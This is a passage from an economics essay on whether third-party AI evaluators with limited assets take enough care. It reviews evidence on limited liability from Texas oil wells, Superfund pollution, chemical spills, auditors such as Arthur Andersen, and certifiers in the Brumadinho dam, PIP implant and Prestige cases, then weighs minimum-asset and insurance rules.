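A global catastrophe would also hurt the people who failed to prevent it. This gives them a reason to be careful even if no court or client would punish them and no one could trace the disaster to their work.

For most disasters, though, an evaluator's employees would bear only a tiny share of the harm. Suppose a catastrophe costs $10 trillion, spread evenly over 8 billion people. Each person loses $1,250, so an evaluator's 50 employees lose $62,500 between them. Lowering the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is then worth about $63 to the whole staff. The figure is larger, but still small, if the harm falls on one country. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, or roughly $48,000 per American, so the same reduction in the probability of a loss that size would be worth about $2,400 to 50 American employees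 combined.

The answer is different for human extinction, because the employees themselves would die. If each of the 50 employees valued their own life at $10 million, the thorough evaluation would be worth $500,000 to them as a group. If they also counted their partners and children, it could be worth more than the $1 million it costs. Fear for their own lives could therefore motivate them more than the evaluator's $50 million bond, at least if they take extinction seriously and believe their tests make a difference.

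That total assumes that the employees decide together and share the cost. An owner who had to pay the $1 million alone would gain only $10,000 in personal safety. Even the whole staff would bear only one part in 160 million of what humanity stands to lose, so they might fund one round of tests to protect themselves and still skip many others that would be worthwhile for everyone else. The people who build these systems face the same danger and build them anyway. Dario Amodei takes the risk of an extreme outcome seriously and still runs a company that develops frontier models, perhaps because he expects others would build them less carefully if Anthropic did not.

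## Measured effects of limited assets on care

The earlier numerical examples used an invented formula for how much less care a firm takes when it has less to lose. Measuring the real relationship requires many firms and harms common enough to count. AI evaluation has few firms and has had no catastrophe, so the closest evidence comes from oil wells, chemical plants and toxic waste.

The most convincing studies use changes in the law that altered how much some firms could lose but left similar firms unaffected. Comparing rich firms with poor ones would not isolate the effect of limited assets, because a small oil producer, for example, may also have older wells and less experienced staff.

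### An insurance requirement for Texas oil producers

Companies are supposed to seal, or "plug", an oil or gas well at the end of its life so it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small company with a few nearly exhausted wells may not have that much money, and if it goes bankrupt, the state may have to pay.

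In 2001 Texas passed a law that required oil producers to buy private insurance against damage they could not pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the law's effects. He compared small producers with large ones, for whom the law changed little because most could already pay for the damage they might cause. Both groups sold oil at the same prices and had the same regulator, so if a change in prices or regulation had reduced pollution, the large producers should have polluted less too.

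The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) compares violations of water-protection rules in the two years before and after the law. Small producers committed noticeably fewer violations afterwards, while large producers showed no meaningful change. Many small producers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production, but Boomhower finds that some high-cost production, whose cost to society may have exceeded its benefit, stopped altogether.

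This fits both of Shavell's predictions, that firms with limited assets take too little care and that they engage in too much risky activity. The fall in violations does not distinguish between the two, because the exit of the worst producers would improve the average record even if the remaining producers became no more careful.

The timing of the requirement makes it easier to attribute the departures to the law. Producers had to renew their operating licences every year in a month assigned by the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, so they could not delay the new requirement by choosing a later renewal date.

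This result is hard to apply to the theory mainly because the law did more than increase what small producers could lose. Insurers also screened producers and charged riskier ones more, based on their finances and safety records. The study is therefore good evidence that small producers had been imposing costs they could not pay, but it cannot show how much more careful a firm becomes with each extra dollar of its own at stake.

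The law also left much of the problem in place. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 "orphan" wells, whose operators had gone out of business without plugging them. According to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, the state held $565 million in financial guarantees from producers, while the projected cost of plugging and cleaning up wells in Texas was $37.9 billion. Solvent producers should pay for many of those wells themselves, so the shortfall is smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, an insurance requirement can improve behaviour while covering only a small part of the possible cost.

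### Parent companies that no longer had to pay

Large companies often own their factories through subsidiaries. Under the US Superfund law, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleanup costs an average of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to collect from its parent company.

Until 1998, the test for whether a parent company was liable for a subsidiary's pollution depended on where the factory was. Courts in some regions held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to, while others required that it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in its 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Since then, a parent has been liable only if it abused the corporate form or operated the polluting facility itself.

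Suppose a subsidiary has $20 million in assets and faces a $43 million clean-up. Under the broader tests, its parent could lose the whole $43 million, but after *Bestfoods* the parent would usually lose only the $20 million. For parents in the affected regions, the decision therefore lowered *W*, the most they could lose, without changing the harm their factories could do.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in those regions with plants where the narrow rule already applied. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, averaging 2.8 plants each. They compared plants owned by the same parent, which rules out differences in company-wide policy, and adjusted for trends in each chemical. In the five years after the decision, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent at the affected plants relative to the others.

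The table shows how the estimate varies between groups of plants. Pollution is on a logarithmic scale, so for a plant that releases a substantial amount, an increase of 0.05 means about 5 percent more pollution.

| Plants | Estimated change in ground pollution |
|---|---|
| All subsidiaries | 0.047 to 0.086 |
| Plants with no parent company | −0.018 to −0.006, indistinguishable from zero |
| Subsidiaries with below-median credit scores | Nearly 0.09 |
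| Subsidiaries with above-median credit scores | Negative, but not reliably different from zero |
| Publicly traded parent, already cleaning up pollution | 0.249 |
| Publicly traded parent, no clean-up under way | 0.057, indistinguishable from zero |
| Publicly traded parent, closer to financial distress | 0.378 |
| Publicly traded parent, further from financial distress | 0.125 |

Pollution did not rise at plants with no parent company, which the decision could not have affected directly. A local recession or a change in public attitudes would have affected those plants too, so neither seems to explain the increase at subsidiaries. The increase came from the subsidiaries with weaker credit, as the theory predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. However, Akey and Appel urge caution about the results for these smaller groups, because the affected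 and unaffected plants within them differed in other ways.

The plants polluted more because they did less to prevent it. They became 15 to 17 percent less likely to modify their production processes to reduce waste, for example by upgrading equipment. Output and employment did not clearly change. The effect was almost entirely on care, whereas in Texas limited assets also affected how much firms produced.

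Cheaper precautions, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, did not decline. This resembles the earlier example of an evaluator that pays for routine checks but does not search for rare dangers.

The study's most obvious weakness is that the plants reported their own pollution. However, a government audit found that plants' estimates were within 3 percent of the surveyors' in most industries, and the law punishes false reports but not high emissions, so misreporting probably does not explain the result. Nearly 85 percent of the plants' reports on individual chemicals showed no ground pollution, so the average depends on a minority of cases.

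An increase of 5 to 9 percent is also small compared with the effect predicted by the model in which a firm with few assets takes no care. But *Bestfoods* changed a parent's losses only if clean-up costs bankrupted a subsidiary, and other laws still limited what operating plants could dump. The estimate therefore measures the effect of removing only part of what a company could lose.

The increase in pollution came from companies whose top executives' pay rose most when the share price became more volatile. Those executives had a personal reason to take risks, and a company's total assets do not reflect that incentive. This result does not fit the simple model, which treats a firm as a single decision-maker interested in expected profit.

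### Strict liability and small plants

Many American states have their own versions of the Superfund law. In 1987, 27 of them held polluters strictly liable, and by 1995, 40 did. The others required proof of negligence. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used these differences to study accidental releases of toxic chemicals. They concluded that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe overall, but that in states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases.

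An earlier version of the study, Alberini and Austin (1999), shows how much the overall result depends on the method. It counts people injured in chemical spills at plants in each state from 1987 to 1995. In a simple comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it. After allowing for permanent differences between states, strict liability was still associated with about 40 percent more injuries.

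This is probably because states with serious spills were more inclined to adopt strict liability. Alberini and Austin therefore predicted each state's choice from its past spills, its industries and other characteristics, and used the prediction in place of the actual law. The result then reversed, and strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half. In a separate estimate that used only states with strict liability, injuries fell much less, by about 10 percent in five years. The reversal is plausible, but past spills may predict later ones for reasons unrelated to the law, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

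The results by plant size are more directly relevant to limited assets. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of large plants made no detectable difference. Under negligence, injuries rose with the number of large plants but had no reliable connection to the number of small ones.

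Strict liability would produce that pattern if it made large firms careful but had less effect on firms that could not pay. The pattern also agrees with Shavell's finding that a negligence rule can motivate some firms whose assets are too small for strict liability to motivate them. However, the study defines a "small" plant as one with fewer than 20 employees, and employee count is a weak indicator of assets. The data are also totals for whole states, so they cannot show whether the small plants caused the additional injuries.

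The connection does not hold for every chemical either. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) found that under strict liability, small firms accounted for a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills, but not of spills of halogenated solvents, a group of industrial chemicals that includes many degreasers.

### Moving dangerous work to firms that cannot pay

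Strict liability may also change which firms do dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Investigators soon discovered that both companies were illegally discharging Kepone into the James River in Virginia, and that Kepone dust covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but Alberini and Austin report that the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

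In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked across hazardous industries at workplace exposures that cause disease only many years later. The damages can be enormous, and the delay gives a company time to move the dangerous task into a separate firm with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered the riskier industries, and suggested that companies were spinning off hazardous work to protect their assets.

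Their evidence covers the number of small firms and does not measure how carefully those firms worked. Ordinary changes in costs and prices can also bring new firms into an industry after liability increases, even if all of them can pay for the harm they cause. A rise in entry is therefore consistent with companies avoiding liability but does not prove it.

In later work on chemical spills, Austin and Alberini (2001) found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to strict liability. Existing small firms may instead have specialized in riskier production, in which case counting new firms would miss the change. Similarly, when old oil wells are sold, they may pass to owners less able to clean them up. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman examine how such sales affect production and clean-up in a recent working paper, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*.

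AI developers also hand dangerous work to smaller firms when they hire outsiders to run hacking tests. They have good reasons to, including the outsiders' skill and independence, and nothing about the 2026 incidents suggests that developers chose Irregular to avoid liability. But if a court held only the evaluator responsible for damage during a test, victims could collect much less than they could from the developer.

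### Applying the evidence to AI evaluators

Together, these studies provide good evidence that limited assets affect care in practice. Boomhower's study and Akey and Appel's are the strongest because each has a credible comparison group, and their findings agree even though one legal change increased firms' responsibility for harm and the other reduced it. The studies of spills and of small firms entering hazardous industries are weaker, but their results are consistent with these findings.

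The firms in these studies caused harm directly. A company that buries waste knows roughly what it buried, and investigators can often find the waste later. Tracing a catastrophe to tests that an evaluator missed would be harder, which probably further weakens the evaluator's incentive to take care, though the pollution studies do not measure this.

Reputation can give a firm with few assets a reason to take care. A refinery pays much the same for a barrel of oil whether or not the producer has plugged its old wells, so a small producer has little future business to lose by leaving them unplugged. An evaluator that depends on its reputation could be more careful than an oil producer with the same assets.

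The two industries are more alike in whom they could harm. Trout argues that market forces encourage care mainly when accidents hurt a company's own customers, and work less well against catastrophes that hurt other people. Contaminated groundwater mostly harms neighbours. Like most victims of an AI catastrophe, they cannot punish the firm responsible by buying elsewhere.

The gap between harm and assets would also be much larger for an evaluator. In the earlier example, a $10 billion catastrophe is 200 times the evaluator's total value. A $43 million clean-up can bankrupt a subsidiary, but it rarely exceeds the responsible company's assets by so much. If care keeps falling as the gap widens, the effect on evaluators could be larger than any in the pollution data. It could also be smaller if evaluators' staff are motivated enough to prevent catastrophes.

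A similar study of evaluators would have to measure their work rather than the resulting harm, much as Akey and Appel counted the measures that plants took to prevent pollution. Researchers could compare how many tests evaluators run, how long they search and how often they miss deliberately planted flaws. With so few evaluators, however, it would be difficult to separate the effect of their finances from the effects of skill, access and motivation.

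## Auditors and certifiers whose clients' losses exceeded their own value

Financial auditors and safety certifiers resemble AI evaluators more closely than oil producers and chemical plants do, because they fail by approving another company's faulty accounts, dam or ship. For decades, they have also worked with clients whose losses could exceed what the auditor or certifier could pay.

*Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000), which the accounting researcher Jere Francis sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000, states that a lawsuit over a 10 percent fall in General Motors' market value would exceed the yearly worldwide revenue of any "Big Five" audit firm. The arithmetic seems wrong for General Motors. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the largest of the five, had revenue of roughly $20 billion, so a 10 percent fall would exceed it only if the client were worth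 more than $200 billion. General Motors was worth far less, but the comparison holds for General Electric and Microsoft, which were worth more than that at the time.

Audit firms also keep little cash to meet such a claim. A commentary in McKenna's newsletter, *The Dig*, gives three reasons: client fees cover the firms' running costs, tax rules encourage partners to take out nearly all the profit each year, and spare cash would attract lawsuits. An audit firm therefore stands to lose mostly future income, like the evaluator in the earlier examples.

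### Arthur Andersen after Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five, had worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion in 2001. Its client Enron, an energy trading company once worth more than $60 billion, went bankrupt that December after admitting it had overstated its profits. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, or about 0.6 percent of Andersen's revenue. If an auditor's other clients serve as collateral for its honesty, as DeAngelo argued, Andersen had far more to lose by indulging Enron than by giving up its fees.

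A large client matters more to the office that audits it than to the audit firm as a whole. Reynolds and Francis measured each client's importance by its share of the combined sales of all its auditor's clients. In their data for 1996, no client reached 0.2 percent of any Big Five firm's national total, but the average client made up about 8 percent of its local office's total. Losing a large client could force an office to cut staff and reduce its partners' pay. The partners who handled Enron in Houston therefore had much more to gain from keeping it than Andersen's partners elsewhere, who shared the risk of a scandal but little of the benefit.

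Andersen collapsed before any court had ruled on its audits. In 2002 prosecutors charged the firm with witness tampering for encouraging staff to destroy documents as Enron came under investigation. *Too Big to Fail* (Cunningham 2006) attributes Andersen's exit to this prosecution, and notes that clients were also leaving and large civil claims were approaching. A jury convicted Andersen, but in 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict because the trial judge had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The ruling did not declare the firm innocent, and by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

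The people at Andersen who lost most were not necessarily those who had made the decisions about Enron. Deloitte hired whole teams from Andersen, totaling 299 partners and 2,255 other staff, and other firms took on hundreds more partners. Firms that hired such teams usually replaced up to $100,000 of the capital each partner had lost. Retired partners lost their pensions, and some new partners still owed as much as $250,000 they had borrowed to join. One partner who was about to retire after 20 years lost $3 million.

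A much smaller liability had already helped bankrupt another audit firm, Laventhol & Horwath, in 1990. The firm, then the seventh largest in the United States, had faced a series of lawsuits. Cunningham cites a $73 million judgment as one cause of the bankruptcy, and notes that the bad publicity made it almost impossible for the firm to find new work.

### Estimates of the risk of ruin

After Andersen's collapse, the remaining "Big Four" lobbied for legal limits on their liability, arguing that a huge judgment could destroy another of them. Talley (2006), in *Cataclysmic Liability Risk Among Big Four Auditors*, tried to measure this danger by estimating how much a firm would have to owe in one year before its partners chose to close it, and how often lawsuits would cost that much.

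Talley imagined a partner with the deciding vote who owns 2 percent of the firm and will retire in 15 years. If the firm closes, this partner will need a year to find a similar job and will lose $10 million in retirement benefits. The partner votes to close the firm when a 2 percent share of the damages exceeds the sum of a year's income, the present value of those benefits and a share of the closing costs. The firm's total damages must therefore exceed a threshold between $454 million and $2.15 billion, depending on its income. The retirement benefits account for only about $137 million of this threshold because they are 15 years away and Talley discounts them at 9 percent a year.

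To estimate the lawsuits, Talley used more than 3,600 cases from 1994 to 2005, about 90 percent of them securities class actions, in which shareholders sue as a group. He estimated that about 8 percent of the cases named one of the largest auditors. Among cases against auditors with a known outcome, the auditor paid nothing in about 16 percent. When auditors did pay, the typical amount was about $13 million, but a few payments reached hundreds of millions. Shareholders sue more often when the stock market is volatile, so he repeated the calculation for several levels of volatility.

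The table gives his estimates for a level close to the historical average. He tested thresholds as low as $250 million because the firms also face lawsuits that aren't in his data. The last column extends his five-year risk estimate to 20 years.

| Damages that would close a firm | Chance that at least one firm closes within a year | Within five years | Chance that none closes in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
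| $250 million | 21.6% | 70.4% | 1% |
| $500 million | 6.5% | 28.6% | 26% |
| $1 billion | 1.6% | 7.6% | 73% |
| $2 billion | 0.3% | 1.7% | 93% |

Talley tested 64 combinations of threshold and volatility. The one-year risk exceeded 50 percent in only one, where it was 50.1 percent, and the five-year risk exceeded 50 percent in eight. In all eight, Talley assumed that $500 million or less would close a firm.

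None of the Big Four has closed in the 20 years since he wrote. That would be strong evidence against the $250 million threshold, at least if lawsuits had continued at the old rate, but it hardly helps to choose between the higher thresholds. Lawsuits also became less dangerous. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) found that between 1996 and 2016 shareholders sued auditors less often and judges dismissed more of the cases. Settlements peaked around 2000 and then fell. Better auditing did not fully explain the change; one cause was the Supreme Court's 2011 *Janus* decision, which narrowed who could be liable for a false statement to investors.

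Donelson (2013), in *The Potential for Catastrophic Auditor Litigation*, also added up annual income, retirement benefits and closing costs to find the threshold. Donelson had newer disclosures from the audit firms about their settlements, legal costs and finances, whereas Talley had guessed some of the most important figures. Donelson put the chance that at least one of the Big Four would close over five years at about 0.6 percent, well below Talley's estimate even for a $2 billion threshold.

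Retirement benefits probably explain much of the gap. When Donelson assumed the firms no longer owed their partners these benefits, the five-year risk rose to as much as 14.1 percent, close to Talley's 13.5 percent for a threshold of $750 million. The benefits must therefore have been a large part of why partners stayed, much larger than the $137 million in Talley's calculation. Partners who would lose their pensions if the firm closed have a reason to stay and pay its debts. An AI evaluator whose staff had no pension at risk and could leave for a developer the next day might close over a much smaller claim.

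Both estimates concern whether audit firms survive, not how carefully they work. Talley assumes that lawsuits arrive regardless of an auditor's care, and acknowledges that this overstates the danger if auditors can avoid lawsuits by doing better work or dropping risky clients. Cunningham thinks they can. If so, a low risk of ruin could partly result from auditors working carefully because they feared ruin.

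Settlements may also understate the harm when an auditor cannot pay for all of it. Two Japanese insurers sued Deloitte for $2 billion over the failure of Fortress Re, an aviation reinsurance company, and reportedly settled for $250 million in 2005. The gap may reflect a weak claim, but plaintiffs also gain little by demanding money a firm doesn't have, so settlements can look affordable partly because the defendant's means limited them. Talley notes that fear of bankrupting a defendant may lower settlements in general.

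### A dam, an implant and two ships

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at a mine owned by Vale near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 272 people, including two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had declared the dam stable. Mines in Brazil must submit such a declaration twice a year and stop using any dam without one. In 2021, Vale agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion) in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais.

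Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) reports that 1,456 survivors and relatives, along with two municipalities, are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for more than €600 million. The court will apply Brazilian law. It began hearing the company's engineers on 2 December 2026 and will probably not decide before 2027.

TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified breast implants made by the French manufacturer PIP. PIP filled many of them with a cheap industrial gel that did not meet medical standards, and some ruptured or leaked. The certification let PIP sell the implants across Europe and in many other countries. Estimates of the number of recipients range from tens of thousands to 400,000.

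France's highest civil court confirmed TÜV Rheinland's liability over defective breast implants in May 2023. For years French courts had ordered only provisional payments, including €3,000 each for about 20,000 women in 2017. In January 2026 a court in Toulon awarded 371 women final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. The women's lawyer expects more rulings like this over the next two years. If 20,000 women received similar amounts, the total would be €120 million to €940 million.

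Ships need a certificate from a classification society, which checks their structure and machinery against technical rules. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a non-profit, had classed the tanker *Prestige*, which broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Spanish courts later put the damage at about €1.5 billion. Spain sued ABS in New York and lost. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* that Spain had not produced enough evidence that ABS had been reckless.

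In an earlier case against ABS, the owner of the cruise ship *Sundancer*, which hit a rock off Canada in 1984, sought $264 million from ABS, which had charged $85,000 for its services. The same appeals court rejected the claim in 1993, treating the size of the difference as evidence that the parties had never intended ABS to bear the loss. A small fee therefore limits what a certifier can pay, and a court may also treat it as a reason to hold that the certifier owes nothing.

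The table compares the four cases, with revenue from company reports. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Certifier and failure | Fee | Revenue before the failure came to light | Harm | Paid or ordered to pay | Later revenue | Latest state of the litigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD, Brumadinho dam | — | About €2.5 billion (2018) | 272 deaths; Vale's settlement of about $7 billion | Nothing yet in the Munich case | More than €3 billion (2024) | Hearings in December 2026; decision likely in 2027 |
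| TÜV Rheinland, PIP implants | — | About €1.3 billion (2010) | Injuries to many thousands of women | €60 million in provisional payments ordered in 2017; final awards of €6,000 to €47,000 each for 371 women | More than €2.5 billion (2024) | Liability confirmed in 2023; more awards due |
| ABS, tanker *Prestige* | — | — | About €1.5 billion | Nothing in the New York case | — | ABS won in 2012 |
| ABS, cruise ship *Sundancer* | $85,000 | — | $264 million claimed | Nothing | — | ABS won in 1993 |

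### How much of the bond they forfeited

Andersen lost almost all of its bond within months, while the two German companies kept most of theirs. Their revenue has grown since the disasters, partly because of inflation and acquisitions, and might have grown faster without the scandals. TÜV SÜD did lose some business directly, because a Brazilian court banned it from issuing new stability reports in the country.

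Delay has reduced the cost to TÜV SÜD. If the Munich court awarded the full €600 million in 2027, eight years after the collapse, it would have been worth about €280 million in 2019 at a discount rate of 10 percent, before any interest the court might add. A criminal case could hurt the company in other ways, but *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, a human rights organization that supports the victims, reports that Munich prosecutors have still not brought charges. Folhapress's *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026) adds that the time limit for a prosecution may run out. The prosecutors blame the delay on the scale of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.

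Clients' own interests probably explain much of the difference from Andersen. Investors rely on audits when they value shares, so a company's share price can fall if its auditor is distrusted. Research that Cunningham cites found that the share prices of Laventhol's clients fell around the time of its bankruptcy, and Andersen's clients had a similar reason to leave. A factory that pays TÜV SÜD to inspect its lifts needs a valid certificate, and a dam collapse in Brazil does not make that certificate less useful. The factory may well keep TÜV SÜD even if its managers think the firm behaved badly in Brazil. AI developers likewise have little reason to drop a discredited evaluator while governments and the public still accept its reports.

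Andersen's clients could also choose among four other large firms. After it closed, the loss of another large firm would have left some clients with almost no choice. KPMG, one of the four, admitted to crimes in selling illegal tax shelters, but in 2005 prosecutors decided to pursue individual employees rather than indict the firm. Cunningham warns that such restraint may lead audit firms to believe they are too big to fail, and so expect never to forfeit their bonds. AI evaluators are much smaller, but developers or governments might also protect one if few others could do its work.

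### Carelessness, deception and honest error

The Brumadinho dispute is about what TÜV SÜD's engineers knew. Prosecutors in Minas Gerais accuse the company's Brazilian office of issuing a false report. They say internal emails from May 2018 suggest that employees knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports the claimants' allegation that staff worried about losing Vale's contracts if they refused to certify its dams. If these claims are true, the engineers had tested enough to find the danger but certified the dam anyway to keep a client.

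TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), the company says that the dam was stable when its engineers signed the declarations, that the declarations met the applicable law and technical standards, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. It also says that its German parent company had no part in issuing them, and that nobody has conclusively shown that the certification caused the collapse. No court has yet decided between these accounts.

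Much of the technical dispute is about the dam's "safety factor", the ratio of the strength holding it together to the forces pushing it toward collapse. A dam with a factor of 1 is at the point of failure. TÜV SÜD based its declaration on a factor of 1.09, and a geotechnical expert will advise the Munich court on whether that was enough. Even if 1.09 was too low, TÜV SÜD could have chosen it by honest mistake, through carelessness or to please Vale.

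PIP hid the industrial gel from inspectors at its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and in 2016 PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence. The French courts found that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, even though PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products themselves, but must act if they see evidence that a product may break the rules.

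Of these cases, PIP probably comes closest to the theory's prediction that a certifier will search too little. But the courts ruled only on whether TÜV Rheinland had done its duty and did not decide why it had fallen short. A wealthier certifier with the same inspection routine might also have missed the gel.

The *Prestige* case offers little evidence that ABS was careless. The appeals court found only that Spain could not prove ABS was reckless, not that ABS had inspected the tanker well. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted the ship's captain of recklessly damaging the environment. Even a competently inspected ship can be involved in a disaster, especially if its condition or handling changes after the inspection.

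Deception is most clearly established at Enron, whose executives committed fraud. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the misleading accounts, but the conviction that ended the firm concerned the destruction of documents, and the Supreme Court overturned it. The case did not settle whether the auditors had carelessly missed the fraud or chosen not to report it.

### The disasters that reputation may have prevented

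These cases are well known because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often certifiers' fear for their reputation prevented a disaster. If certifiers refused to approve 99 unsafe dams for every one they wrongly passed, the news would still be about the one that collapsed. Other certifiers may have refused to approve the Brumadinho dam, since prosecutors say they had already pointed out risks in it, but Vale still obtained its declaration from TÜV SÜD.

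A better test would compare decisions that certifiers made before anyone knew which clients would fail. Reynolds and Francis did this with 2,439 American companies that had lost money or run short of cash in 1996. Auditors gave 224 of these companies a "going concern" warning, meaning that the auditor seriously doubted the company would survive another year. Such a warning often drives the client to another auditor, so an auditor worried about its fees is likely to issue fewer of them to important clients.

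Reynolds and Francis found that the more important a company was to its auditor's local office, the more likely it was to receive a warning, even after adjusting for its size and financial health. In a broader sample, important clients also had less freedom to use accounting estimates to improve their reported profits. They concluded that auditors were protecting their reputations, because a scandal at a large client would attract more attention and bigger lawsuits.

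This suggests that auditors can become stricter as the possible harm grows, at least while they still have more to lose. Most of the clients were much smaller than General Motors, so their auditors could probably have paid for a failed audit. The study therefore does not test what happens once the harm exceeds the auditor's value. A company that goes bankrupt soon after a clean report also exposes its auditor within a year or so, probably much sooner than a rare danger would expose an AI evaluator that missed it.

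## Raising what can be lost: capital, insurance and shared liability

In the running example, the evaluator has $50 million to lose but would need to have $2 billion at stake for a thorough evaluation to be worth its cost. Lawmakers could try to close this gap by requiring evaluators to hold more capital or buy insurance. They could also increase what developers stand to lose, but this would affect evaluators only by changing the kind of evaluation that developers and their insurers ask for.

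### Minimum assets

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied a rule that bars people from a dangerous activity unless they have a minimum level of assets. The rule keeps out those with the least to lose, who would take the least care. It also keeps out some people whose work would do more good than harm even if they were careless. In Shavell's main model, people cannot change how much they own, so the rule does not make the remaining participants more careful.

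He proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Someone with assets just below that harm already behaves almost efficiently, so excluding them would prevent very little harm and lose the benefit of their work.

A minimum of $100 million would exclude the example evaluator, and METR too, if its finances still resemble its 2024 accounts. An evaluator that just met the minimum would gain only $50,000 from being thorough, which is less than it would save by being lax. The rule could shut out a small non-profit whose staff work carefully for their own reasons, while doing little to improve the firms that remain.

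However, firms can raise more money to meet a minimum asset requirement. Shavell expects this to justify a higher requirement, because fewer competent firms would have to leave. He also cites a 1995 model by the economist Rohan Pitchford in which asset requirements lead investors to put more capital into a firm, which then takes more care.

The extra capital could be expensive. The example evaluator would have to raise $1.95 billion to have $2 billion at stake. If it kept the money in safe investments that earned 5 percentage points less than its investors demanded, the capital would cost $97.5 million a year, or about $4.9 million for each of its 20 engagements. It currently charges $1 million per engagement. Society gains $9 million from each thorough evaluation after paying for the extra testing, so the capital could still be worth its cost, but developers would have little reason to pay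 nearly six times the current fee. The evaluator would also lose the capital only if a court held it liable.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could cover $2 billion of an evaluator's liability without requiring the evaluator to own that much. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 might cause $1 million of harm. A precaution that lowers the probability of harm by 0.1 percentage points saves this person $100 in expected liability. If the law requires $500,000 of cover and the insurer can observe the person's care, the same precaution saves $500 in premiums. Shavell finds that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is better for society than the best asset requirement.

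The same would be true of the example evaluator if it had to carry $2 billion of cover. A lax evaluation adds a 0.05 percent chance of a claim, so an insurer that noticed the skipped tests would charge an extra $1 million. That charge plus the $25,000 the evaluator already saves by protecting its reputation would just exceed the cost of being thorough.

An insurer that could not tell good evaluations from bad ones would charge the same premium for both, so the evaluator would have no new reason to be thorough. Shavell explains that insurance can reduce care in two ways in that case. The first is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. A person who faces $100,000 of liability but has $80,000 of cover risks only $20,000. The second is that the premium leaves less to lose for people whom a judgment would bankrupt even with insurance. Someone with $200,000 who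 spends $30,000 on a premium can lose only the remaining $170,000.

Ordinary moral hazard may be weaker for an evaluator whose main asset is its reputation, because an insurance payment doesn't bring back lost clients. But premiums can reduce the reputational bond. If an insurer assumed that all of the evaluator's work was lax and charged $1 million for each engagement, premiums would total $20 million a year. Even if clients paid $18 million of this through higher fees, the evaluator's surplus would fall from $5 million to $3 million a year. Its bond would shrink from $50 million to $30 million, and its gain from a thorough evaluation would fall from $25,000 to $15,000.

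Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can be worse than an asset requirement when insurers cannot observe how much care the insured party takes. Insurance can still be better if the main problem is that too many people engage in the activity, because the premium makes them take more of the risk into account. An evaluator that had to pay for $2 billion of cover might turn down work it lacked the skill to do well.

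Cyber insurance offers some evidence of how well insurers judge technical work. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that when insurers began covering companies against cyberattacks, most relied on long questionnaires, which often missed important details of how a company had set up its defences. They based premiums mostly on the company's revenue or industry, so companies with better security often did not pay less. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to assess, because most insurers are unlikely to employ the necessary experts.

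An insurer covering an AI evaluator would struggle to judge the evaluator's work, because the few people able to do so mostly work for other evaluators or for developers. The insurer might have to hire one evaluator to check another.

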